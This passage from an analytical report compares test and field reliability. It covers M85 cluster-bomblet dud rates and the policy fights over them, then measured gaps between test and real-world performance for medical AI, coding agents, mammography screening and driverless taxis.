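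Some of the armed duds may also have been unarmed until they hit the ground. In a separate test, a single hammer blow armed an M85. A hard landing might do the same, but by then the bomblet would have lost the spin that normally lights the delay. If this was common in Lebanon, failures to arm caused more than half of the duds, and failures of the backup caused fewer of them than the number of armed duds suggests.

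A stronger charge could plausibly cause more failures to arm, but the rough projection for six modules was a total dud rate of about 2%, well below the 10% in the survey. Unless the effect of spin is much steeper at the top charge, something else must have contributed.

The backup may still have helped. In the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), Colin King judged that bomblets with self-destruct fuzes failed significantly less often in Lebanon than older types without them. But the M85 also had a better fuze design and was manufactured and stored differently, so he and his co-authors could not attribute the whole difference to the backup.

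They could separate failures of the shell from failures of the bomblet, and armed duds from unarmed ones, but not the effects of charge, age, manufacture and storage. Firing some of the Israeli stock at Hjerkinn with four, five and six charge modules would have helped. A dud rate near 10% there would have suggested that the ammunition or the charge caused the failures in Lebanon, while a rate near 1% would have suggested that the cause was local conditions the survey did not identify.

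### Why testers use good ground

The conditions that make duds rare also make them easy to count. On a bare, flat field, microphones and cameras can record each explosion, and soldiers can see what is left. In deep snow, mud or thick vegetation, soldiers may have to dig for each dud, which is slow, expensive and dangerous. Testers also need to recover the duds to learn why they failed, but Springer told the Red Cross meeting that they may never recover them, and that those they do recover are heavily damaged.

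The number of possible conditions also makes testing difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a dud rate is below 1%, a tester needs at least 299 bomblets with no duds, which takes seven M85 shells. Five kinds of ground, three temperatures, three charges and two ages of stock would make 90 combinations. Testing each one to that standard would take at least 630 shells, and far more if any bomblets failed. Norway's 2006 trial, its most thorough, used 192 shells. Springer said that tests could not economically cover all conditions of use, and that nothing adequately substitutes for real ageing.

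Testers can still learn something useful without trying every combination. If they had fired 20 shells into soft ground, with the assumed 10% failure rate on impact, nearly 100 M85 bomblets would have depended on their backup, compared with 35 in the whole Norwegian trial at Hjerkinn.

Kenneth Israel's task force recommended that the American armed services test munitions in a broad range of realistic environments. In 2005 it found no statistically significant data on reliability outside proving grounds, and no effort to collect any. Cost and danger were two reasons, and the Pentagon's goal of 99% reliability for new cluster munitions was another. The task force warned that others might mistake lower results from tests in poor conditions for a failure to meet that goal.

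## Who counted the duds, and what did they gain from a low figure?

Armies and manufacturers tested cluster munitions themselves, and both had reasons to want a dud rate below 1%. In the 2000s, that threshold began to affect whether a government could export a cluster munition, keep using it or exempt it from a ban. The same test could put a weapon above or below 1%, depending on which duds the testers counted and which results they averaged.

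### Counting only armed duds

The hazardous dud rate excludes unarmed duds. In a hypothetical test described by King and colleagues, counting every dud gives a rate of 7%, while excluding the 315 unarmed ones gives 0.7%. The bomblet would fail a 1% limit on the first count and pass it on the second.

In Norway's 2006 trial of the M85, the failure rate was 1.11%, just over the Norwegian limit, but the hazardous dud rate was only 0.10%. Israel Military Industries, the manufacturer, quoted a hazardous dud rate of 0.06%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.06%, a tester would have to fire 4,992 bomblets, or 102 shells, without leaving a single armed dud. King and colleagues estimated that around 5% of all bomblets at the Lebanese sites were armed duds, about 83 times the manufacturer's figure.

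Engineers have good reason to count armed duds separately, because both the impact fuze and the backup failed in them. But the number of armed duds measures the danger only if unarmed duds are harmless. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian army and its research institute had long believed they were, and the institute designed handling tests to prove it.

The researchers tested the unarmed duds from the 2006 firings, 95 M85s and 41 German DM1383s. They put almost all of these in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of the 93 M85s in the mixers, 18 exploded (19%), as did 14 of the 40 DM1383s (35%). The researchers also dropped duds up to three times from 12 metres onto a steel floor, which set off 2.4% of the M85s.

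A spring-loaded pin should keep an M85 from arming unless the bomblet spins very fast. The mixers turned far too slowly to release the pin by spin alone, but the jolts and vibration seem to have helped release it. King and colleagues added that a curious child could open the small tab that holds the pin's spring in place.

Half an hour in a cement mixer is severe treatment, so 19% isn't the chance that an unarmed dud will explode when someone picks it up. Still, leaving these duds out of the hazardous dud rate amounts to assuming they pose no risk. If the 315 unarmed duds in the made-up test exploded as often as the M85s did in the mixers, about 61 would go off, more than the 35 duds that the rate includes.

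### Averaging good and bad results

Averaging can also lower a published rate. Britain's defence ministry pooled the 2.3% dud rate from its 2005 trial of the M85 with the 0.74% from acceptance tests to get 1.9%, which it reported in a March 2006 letter to Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, a British campaign group.

Such an average depends on how many bomblets the testers fired in each test. If the ministry weighted the two results by the number of bomblets, about three-quarters of the bomblets must have come from the trial. An equal split would have given an average of 1.5%, and taking three-quarters from the acceptance tests would have given 1.1%. An army could therefore lower its published failure rate by running more of the tests in which its ammunition does well.

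The 2005 trial used bomblets already in service, not new ones from the factory, so 2.3% was probably the better guide to the dud rate of what British soldiers would fire. In fairness, the ministry disclosed the 2.3% in the same letter, in response to a freedom-of-information request. Even its average was well above the 0.74% that British commanders had assumed in Iraq.

Norway's 1.11% dud rate for the M85 was also an average, taken over two propellant charges. The testers fired a third of the bomblets with the higher charge. If they had fired no more than about 14% with it, the average would have been below 1% and the M85 would have met the Norwegian limit.

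### Sales and the treaty talks

Israel Military Industries exported the M85 bomblet in shells for all the main artillery calibres and licensed production in seven countries. In February 2007 it wrote to an Australian Senate committee considering a bill to ban cluster munitions. It compared the M85's hazardous dud rate of 0.06% with rates of 20% to 40% that it said the United Nations had reported for three older American bomblets. King and colleagues pointed out that the American figures obviously covered all duds, not just hazardous ones, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the M85's advantage.

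By then, governments were discussing what an international ban should cover. Britain proposed banning only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism, which would have exempted the M85. Germany proposed immediately ending the use of bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more, counting only armed duds. In the Norwegian trial, about one dud in ten had armed. At that ratio, the German limit would have allowed a total dud rate of nearly 10%. King and colleagues thought even some of the worst older bomblets might have passed.

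The dud rate also mattered in decisions about individual attacks. International law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *UXO and proportionality assessments* (Moyes, 2007) reported that the British ministry had acknowledged taking the risk from unexploded munitions into account in this judgement. The M85s that Britain fired in Iraq would leave about 2,400 duds at the 2.3% dud rate measured two years later, about three times as many as at the 0.74% its commanders had assumed. Human Rights Watch thought that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into taking less care over where they fired.

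### American law and policy

The US Congress first restricted exports of cluster munitions in December 2007, for one year, and made the restriction permanent in 2009. Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Bans Cluster Bomb Exports* (2009) described the rule as requiring a dud rate below 1%, and said the organisation had worked closely with the senator who secured it. So some campaigners had themselves supported a numerical limit.

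The version that President Obama signed in December 2009 allows exports only if the bomblets, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Counting only armed bomblets makes the limit much easier to meet, but applying it to every intended environment makes it harder, because a result from one gravel range is not enough. In the Norwegian trial, about 0.10% of the M85s that armed became duds, a tenth of what the law permits. In Lebanon the share was more than 5%, so the M85 would have exceeded the limit even with unarmed bomblets excluded.

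A separate Pentagon policy of June 2008 applied to America's own use of these weapons. From 2019, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded on the battlefield, and no commander could waive the rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017), the policy would have removed nearly all existing American cluster munitions from the active stockpile by the end of 2018.

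| Rule | Limit | Duds that count | M85 in the 2006 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian policy, 2004 | 1% or less | All | 1.11%, over the limit |
| German treaty proposal, 2007 | Under 1% | Armed only | 0.10%, within it |
| US policy on use, 2008 | Under 1% | All | 1.11%, over the limit |
| US export law, December 2009 | 1% or less | Only "after arming" | 0.10%, within it |

American officials made a serious military case for cluster munitions. One shell can hit many targets across an area, including troops whose exact position is unknown, so a small force can fight a larger one with fewer guns and aircraft. In some Army and Marine units, these weapons provided up to half the artillery and rocket support. Officials also argued that an army without them would fire heavier barrages of ordinary shells and rockets, which could destroy more of the surrounding infrastructure.

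The 1% goal gave engineers a specific target and influenced what the Pentagon bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a type of guided rocket because up to 5% of its bomblets failed, and the Air Force bought bombs that met the limit. Armies also want fewer duds because, as Kenneth Israel's task force warned, duds kill friendly soldiers and obstruct their movement. An army that deceives itself about the dud rate therefore puts its own troops at risk.

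But replacing the old stock went slowly. In November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, abandoned the 2019 deadline and allowed commanders to use the older weapons in extreme situations until enough replacements were available. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that removing the older weapons would have created "a critical capability gap" and risked much greater military and civilian casualties. Shanahan also cited the need to prepare for a possible war with North Korea.

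The new policy also relaxed the standard for purchases. A new cluster munition could have a dud rate above the 1% limit if it had "advanced features to minimize the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

### Incentives and motives

The incentives are well documented, but they don't show why particular officials chose particular figures. Landmine Action's *Out of Balance* accused British officials of disregarding questions and playing down the harm to civilians. Moyes, the group's policy manager, suspected that producers and armies had settled on 1% because it was the lowest dud rate they could reasonably achieve in tests. This is plausible, but Moyes was a campaigner inferring other people's motives.

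Norway is a good reason for caution about inferring bias from a stake in the result. It owned 53,000 cluster shells, 40% of its artillery ammunition, so it had a lot to lose from a high dud rate. For years its government seems to have sincerely believed that the rate was below 1%. When the 2006 trial found that the M85's dud rate was over the limit, Norway published the result, kept its moratorium and led the negotiations for a ban.

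The manufacturer's letter to the Australian committee is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The manufacturer used the term "hazardous dud rate" for its own product, so it presumably knew this was not the usual count.

### Who could check the figures?

Clearance teams could count duds, but usually only the army that had fired the bomblets knew how many it had fired. Israel Military Industries did not answer questions from King and colleagues.

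Test results were also hard to check. King and colleagues found that most manufacturers and governments would not publish their data or the details of their tests, and that the few who did were often vague. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a dud rate of 1% includes unarmed duds, averages several tests or applies only to hard ground.

Even the American military could not readily check its figures against combat results, because it had no system for recording failures in combat. Kenneth Israel's task force recommended a shared database of the type, quantity and location of all munitions fired, for use during and immediately after operations. The task force mainly wanted to help troops move safely and to speed up clearance, but the database would also have provided the number of bomblets fired, which clearance surveys lack. Under the 2017 policy, the armed services were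 to continue recording their use of cluster munitions and to share the information clearance teams needed.

Norway's 2006 trial, which followed press reports of poor results, came closest to an independent check before the Lebanon survey. The trial was not fully independent because the Norwegian army was testing its own ammunition, but neither the army nor the research institute had made the M85. The result is more credible because it went against Norway's interest in keeping its shells.

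The Lebanon survey was independent of the manufacturer and of the army that had fired the shells, but a high dud rate for the best-known modern bomblet was useful to all its backers. Norwegian People's Aid, one of the three organisations behind the survey, opposed cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the research while Norway was leading the treaty talks, and Moyes edited the report. Landmine Action had been calling for a British moratorium since 2000.

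The survey's sponsorship is a reason to examine it closely, and King and colleagues published enough site-by-site evidence for a sceptic to do so. Some of their choices, such as leaving out duds they could not verify, lowered the dud rate. When a manufacturer publishes only a percentage, a sceptic cannot recalculate it. The survey's small sample is a more serious weakness than its sponsorship.

The campaigners' case also did not depend entirely on a high dud rate. If Israel fired four million bomblets into Lebanon, even a 1% rate would have left 40,000 duds.

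### A treaty without a failure rate

In May 2008 the governments agreed on the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Article 2 sets no maximum failure rate. Instead, it exempts a munition that would otherwise fall under the ban if it has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
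- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 has none of the features that would exempt it from the ban on cluster munitions. A shell holds dozens of M85s, each weighs 292 grams and falls without seeking a target, and its fuze and self-destruct mechanism are not electronic. It would remain banned even if every test found a dud rate of 0.06%.

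King and colleagues had argued that a failure-rate limit would need agreed test methods, open data and an unusually thorough system of inspection, which few governments or manufacturers would accept. Criteria based on number and weight avoid that problem, because an inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell without knowing how often they fail. These criteria also address the harm that cluster munitions do when they explode as intended over a wide area.

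A munition could meet all five of these criteria and still fail often, though it could leave no more than nine explosive duds. Norwegian People's Aid illustrated how much the number of explosives matters with an American missile that comes in two versions, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If both had a failure rate of 10%, 500 missiles of the first version would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

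### New claims about low dud rates

Lithuania announced in September 2024 that it would leave the treaty, and in 2025 it became the first country to do so. It cited the threat from Russia, Common Dreams reported. Supporters of cluster munitions have also pointed to improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid responded in September 2025 by re-releasing the M85 report by King and colleagues with a new foreword. The organisation rejected the claim that any bomblet could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and said that no new cluster munition changed the report's main conclusions.

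That is a stronger claim than the Lebanon survey can support, because it covered one type of bomblet at a few sites. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed a $210 million American military order for a weapon that works differently, the XM1208, an artillery shell with nine bomblets that explode in the air. Its makers designed it for a dud rate below 1%. The company behind the M85 developed an earlier version, and Tomer, an Israeli state-owned firm, now produces it. The US Army also wants the shells made in the United States, and Responsible Statecraft reports that the Army has sought contractors who can make at least 30,000 a year.

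The XM1208 may well leave fewer duds than older shells. Soft ground should matter less because its bomblets explode before landing, and each shell carries only nine. Even at a 10% failure rate, a shell would leave an average of 0.9 duds, compared with 4.9 for an M85 shell at the same rate. But any bomblet that fails in the air depends on a backup, and tests may exercise that backup as rarely as the Norwegian trial exercised the M85's. The XM1208 also would not qualify for the treaty's exemption, because the Army wants it for attacking areas where the enemy's exact location is unknown.

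When The Intercept asked about the XM1208 shell's failure rate, the Army answered that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's policy on cluster munitions. Since 2017, a weapon has been able to comply through "advanced features" alone, so this answer does not establish a dud rate below 1%. Testers would need to fire at least 34 shells without finding a dud to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

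In March 2026 five members of Congress asked the Pentagon for the XM1208's dud rate and the conditions in which testers had measured it. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), in *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*, noted that Tomer's contract covers testing as well as production. A clearance survey in Lebanon may offer a way to check the figure in the field. In 2025 the Guardian published photographs of a spent shell of the earlier version there, which suggests that Israel has already used it, and surveyors could count the duds it left.

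## How far do AI systems fall short of their test results?

Published results are mixed. Researchers at one hospital found that a widely used sepsis alarm performed much worse than its developer had reported, but its replacement did about as well at four health systems as in the developer's tests. Chatbots named a relevant illness in 95% of test cases, while members of the public who consulted them did so in barely a third. AI-supported breast screening did well in a large trial, and driverless taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

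These comparisons are harder to interpret than the M85 comparison. King and colleagues counted duds much as the Norwegian testers had, so mainly the setting changed. Most of the AI studies also changed who used the system or what counted as success.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

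Epic's information sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC only measures how well the model ranks patients, so it is not a reliability figure. The number of cases the alarm misses also depends on the score a hospital chooses as the threshold for the alarm.

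The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a check at the university's own hospital, where researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The alarm caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors had usually acted without needing the alarm. The alarm also went off in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

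Much of the drop from Epic's figure seems to come from a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

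The two AUCs therefore differ partly because they measure different things, as a dud rate and a hazardous dud rate do. Michigan's is more useful to a hospital, since an alarm adds little once the doctor has ordered treatment. But the drop to 0.63 doesn't show that the model did worse in the field than in Epic's test when both are measured the same way.

The Michigan result also came from a single hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside checks of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the Michigan result the canonical case of pre-release evaluation missing failures in real use. It is the best-known case, but on its own it is a poor guide to how the model performed at other hospitals.

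### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can retune on data from its own past patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 in Epic's tests at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, starting when each switched to the new version.

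To compare the four, they set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. They left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores for such patients. The last column below counts those patients as missed.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity if those count as missed |
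|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

At two of the health systems, the new model's AUC was about the same as Epic had reported, and at the other two it was higher. The new model also beat the original, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The original's best AUC was slightly above the range on Epic's old information sheet.

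The AUC still depends heavily on what counts as one case. At Michigan, it is 0.82 when each hospital visit is one case, but 0.72 when each 15-minute score is a separate prediction of whether the patient will develop sepsis during the stay. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

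Wong and colleagues point out that the alarm was already running during the study, so it may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, which could have inflated the model's accuracy. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small. All four systems had retuned the model, and nobody knows how it would have performed without retuning. The study didn't measure whether patients fared better.

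Refitting a model to local data can improve its performance a lot. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had performed well where its developers built it. Its AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but rose to 0.75 after researchers refitted it to local data.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a randomised trial at Oxford, found the largest drop. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios and say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

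| | Chatbot alone | Person using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The failure rate for naming a condition rose from about 5% to more than 65%. People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

Bean and colleagues tested the same models alone and with human participants, but the participants added steps that could fail. A chatbot tested alone received the whole scenario. A participant had to decide which symptoms to mention, and then pick out the right condition from the chatbot's replies. Many left out important details, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. If the chatbot's part succeeds 95% of the time and the whole system succeeds 34.5% of the time, then by the product rule for chains, the human steps succeed about 36% of the time.

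The trial shows that a model's score on written cases can be a very poor estimate of how well people will do with its help, but it doesn't measure how often today's chatbots would fail with real patients. The participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or ask more questions. The chatbots are also old by now, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details.

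### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often judge AI agents by whether their code passes automatic tests, but passing is usually not enough for code to be accepted into a software project. On open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, volunteers called maintainers review each proposed change (a "pull request") and decide whether to merge it.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

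All four submissions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One also got the main function of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do a typical task from scratch. So the agent's work was often useful even though nobody could merge it unchanged. Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all submissions that passed the tests were ready to merge, a sample of four would still include none that were ready about 6% of the time.

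METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger and better study. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 past problems from open-source projects, each with automatic tests for checking solutions. METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

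Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 changes. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% could reasonably be anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

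Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for code that broke something else or failed to solve the problem, and those are failures by almost any definition.

Both studies compared different judgments of the same agent-written code. Neither measured how the code performed in use, so they don't show how often it would have failed there. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the gap may be different for current agents.

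An earlier METR trial studied AI use under conditions closer to those in the field. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. But the trial measured the developers' speed, which can fall even if the AI's output is usually correct. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability were still limited and not standardised, which makes it hard to find both a test figure and a field figure for the same agent.

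### The 300,000 medical conversations

Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study as evidence of the evaluation gap. In that study, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions". These interactions appear to have been test calls, however, so AI still seems to lack a large field study.

*Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) is about a telephone agent from the American company Hippocratic AI. The agent handles patient education, follow-up calls and administrative questions, and doesn't diagnose. The paper reports that 6,234 American nurses and physicians evaluated 307,038 calls with it. Bhimani is a co-founder of the company and its chief medical officer. In Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3*, the chief executive describes hiring these clinicians "to test our product" and calls the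 conversations "test calls".

The results also mostly improved from version to version. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38% in later ones. Advice that could have caused minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00% in the latest version.

The study is good evidence that thousands of realistic calls can expose errors that a benchmark would miss, but it can't show how much worse the agent does with patients than in tests. The company mentions 1.85 million calls that earlier versions made with real patients. If clinicians scored a random sample of those calls by the same rules, the company could compare results in the field with its test results.

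### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) measured the effect of AI during real appointments. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where some of the 106 clinicians had an AI tool that advised them as they worked. Physicians who reviewed the visits found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors.

The study reports each reduction in relative terms and gives the number of visits needed to avoid one error. These figures are enough to estimate the error rate in each group.

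| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without AI | Implied rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The tool helped, but nearly half of the visits with it still seem to have had a treatment error. The reviewers presumably counted minor lapses too, so this doesn't mean that half the patients got harmful treatment.

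The researchers also had language models review the visits. One of them, GPT-4.1, found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. As with METR's code reviews, automatic grading gave a more favorable result than human review.

The tool had no earlier test score on the same measure, so the study can't show whether it fell short of expectations. Trained clinicians in this study made fewer mistakes with AI advice, while members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing from it, although the two studies also used different tools and tasks.

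Expert users don't remove every risk. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which AI guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. Some of the remaining advice was harmful, and the clinicians didn't reliably notice. A reliability rate of 99% still means ten failures in every thousand visits, and it doesn't measure how serious they are.

### Breast screening and driverless taxis

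The strongest field evidence in AI's favour comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest images, and one read the rest with the software's help.

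Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and the usual method found 73.8%, so AI reduced the share missed by about a quarter, without causing more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

Cancers found between one screening and the next, which the trial counted as missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, about 29% more when calculated from the published figures. Some of those may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Even so, the trial is good evidence that the AI worked in routine screening, at least with the equipment and radiologists of one Swedish programme.

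Driverless taxis have a longer record in the field. Waymo runs most of those in the United States, and its researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities.

That percentage is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. Waymo's staff also chose the methods. Human crash rates are uncertain too, because drivers don't report every accident. But the difference is large, and American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated cars, so outsiders can check much of the data.

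Neither study measured the gap between test and field performance the way the M85 survey did. Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported screening with radiologists, and Kusano and colleagues compared driverless cars with human drivers. A system can beat people in the field and still do worse there than in its own tests. But these results do rule out the idea that AI systems generally disappoint in the field.

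### How tests can understate performance

A study of real cases can make a system look worse than it will be in use if the researchers deliberately choose difficult cases, just as a benchmark full of hard problems can. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an AI system on the real records of 277 English patients, drawn from a database of more than two million adults. The researchers picked patients to cover a wide range of complexity and risk, so the failure rate in the sample isn't the rate a typical surgery would see. However, the same kinds of failure appeared at every level of complexity, so they would also occur in simpler cases.

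Automatic tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests in coding benchmarks can fail alternative correct solutions because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change. This error seems to have been uncommon in METR's 2026 study, where maintainers looked at a small set of AI changes that had failed the automatic tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

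Wrongly rejecting good work and wrongly accepting bad work pull the score in opposite directions. The measured pass rate is

P = r × (1 − s) + (1 − r) × g

where r is the true success rate, s is the share of good answers that the test rejects, and g is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Suppose both errors happen 10% of the time. A system that really succeeds 30% of the time would score 34%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would score only 74%. So the same imperfect test flatters a weak system and penalises a strong one. As models improve, wrongly rejected answers make up more of their apparent failures, and a benchmark that once overstated performance may begin to understate it.

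Weak tools and instructions have a similar effect. In 2025, METR used a basic agent with simple tools for editing files and running code. METR thought better tools or instructions written for each project might have improved the agent's results considerably. A company that depends on an agent has good reason to make these improvements.

A test that allows only one attempt can also understate how often an agent succeeds with feedback. If an agent succeeds on 40% of first attempts, and a reviewer's comments let it repair half of its failures, it eventually succeeds on 70% of tasks. The test would measure 40%, which is right for someone who uses the agent without reviewing its work but too low for someone who spends the time to review it.

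### The comparisons side by side

Only the first five rows below compare a test result with a more realistic one. The last three compare work done by people alone with work done by AI or with its help.

| System | Test result or human baseline | Result in use, or closer to it | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sepsis model | AUC 0.76–0.83 | AUC 0.63 at Michigan | Definition and timing of sepsis; hospital |
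| Revised sepsis model | AUC 0.83–0.86 | AUC 0.82–0.92 | Hospitals; each had retuned the model |
| Chatbots on medical scenarios | 94.9% named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | A person described the case and chose the answer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 15 coding tasks | 4 passed automatic tests | None ready to merge | Standard of success |
| Five models on SWE-bench Verified | Score from automatic tests | 24 points lower, after adjustment | Maintainers judged the code |
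| AI advice in Penda's clinics | Clinicians without AI | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Clinicians had AI advice |
| AI-supported mammography | 73.8% of cancers found | 80.5% | AI replaced some of the second readings |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Human drivers in the same cities | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes | No human driver |

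## Which differences between tests and real use lower AI reliability?

In use, AI systems often meet inputs that neither their training nor their tests covered. The systems may also have seen the test questions in training, and tests tend to favour short, clear, easily scored tasks in tidy surroundings. Most of these differences have some counterpart in the munitions record. Better tests could correct for most of them and give a more accurate figure, but they would not make the system more reliable. Testers can do least about situations nobody has thought of and changes made after release.

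### Unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. It can change how often known situations occur, or introduce situations in which nobody has measured the system's success rate.

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

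The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, of which about 25% were correct. People often quote the two figures together as if the program had scored 90% in an earlier test, but Simpson gave no earlier score. The headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated in its news round-up, correctly describes the 90% as what the AI "thought".

This evidence is thin because it rests on one official's remarks and doesn't include the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The failure also appeared in a test rather than in combat, so a second sensor was enough to expose it. Simpson blamed the training data. Photographs of foreign missiles from unusual angles are scarce, which makes such a program hard to train and test.

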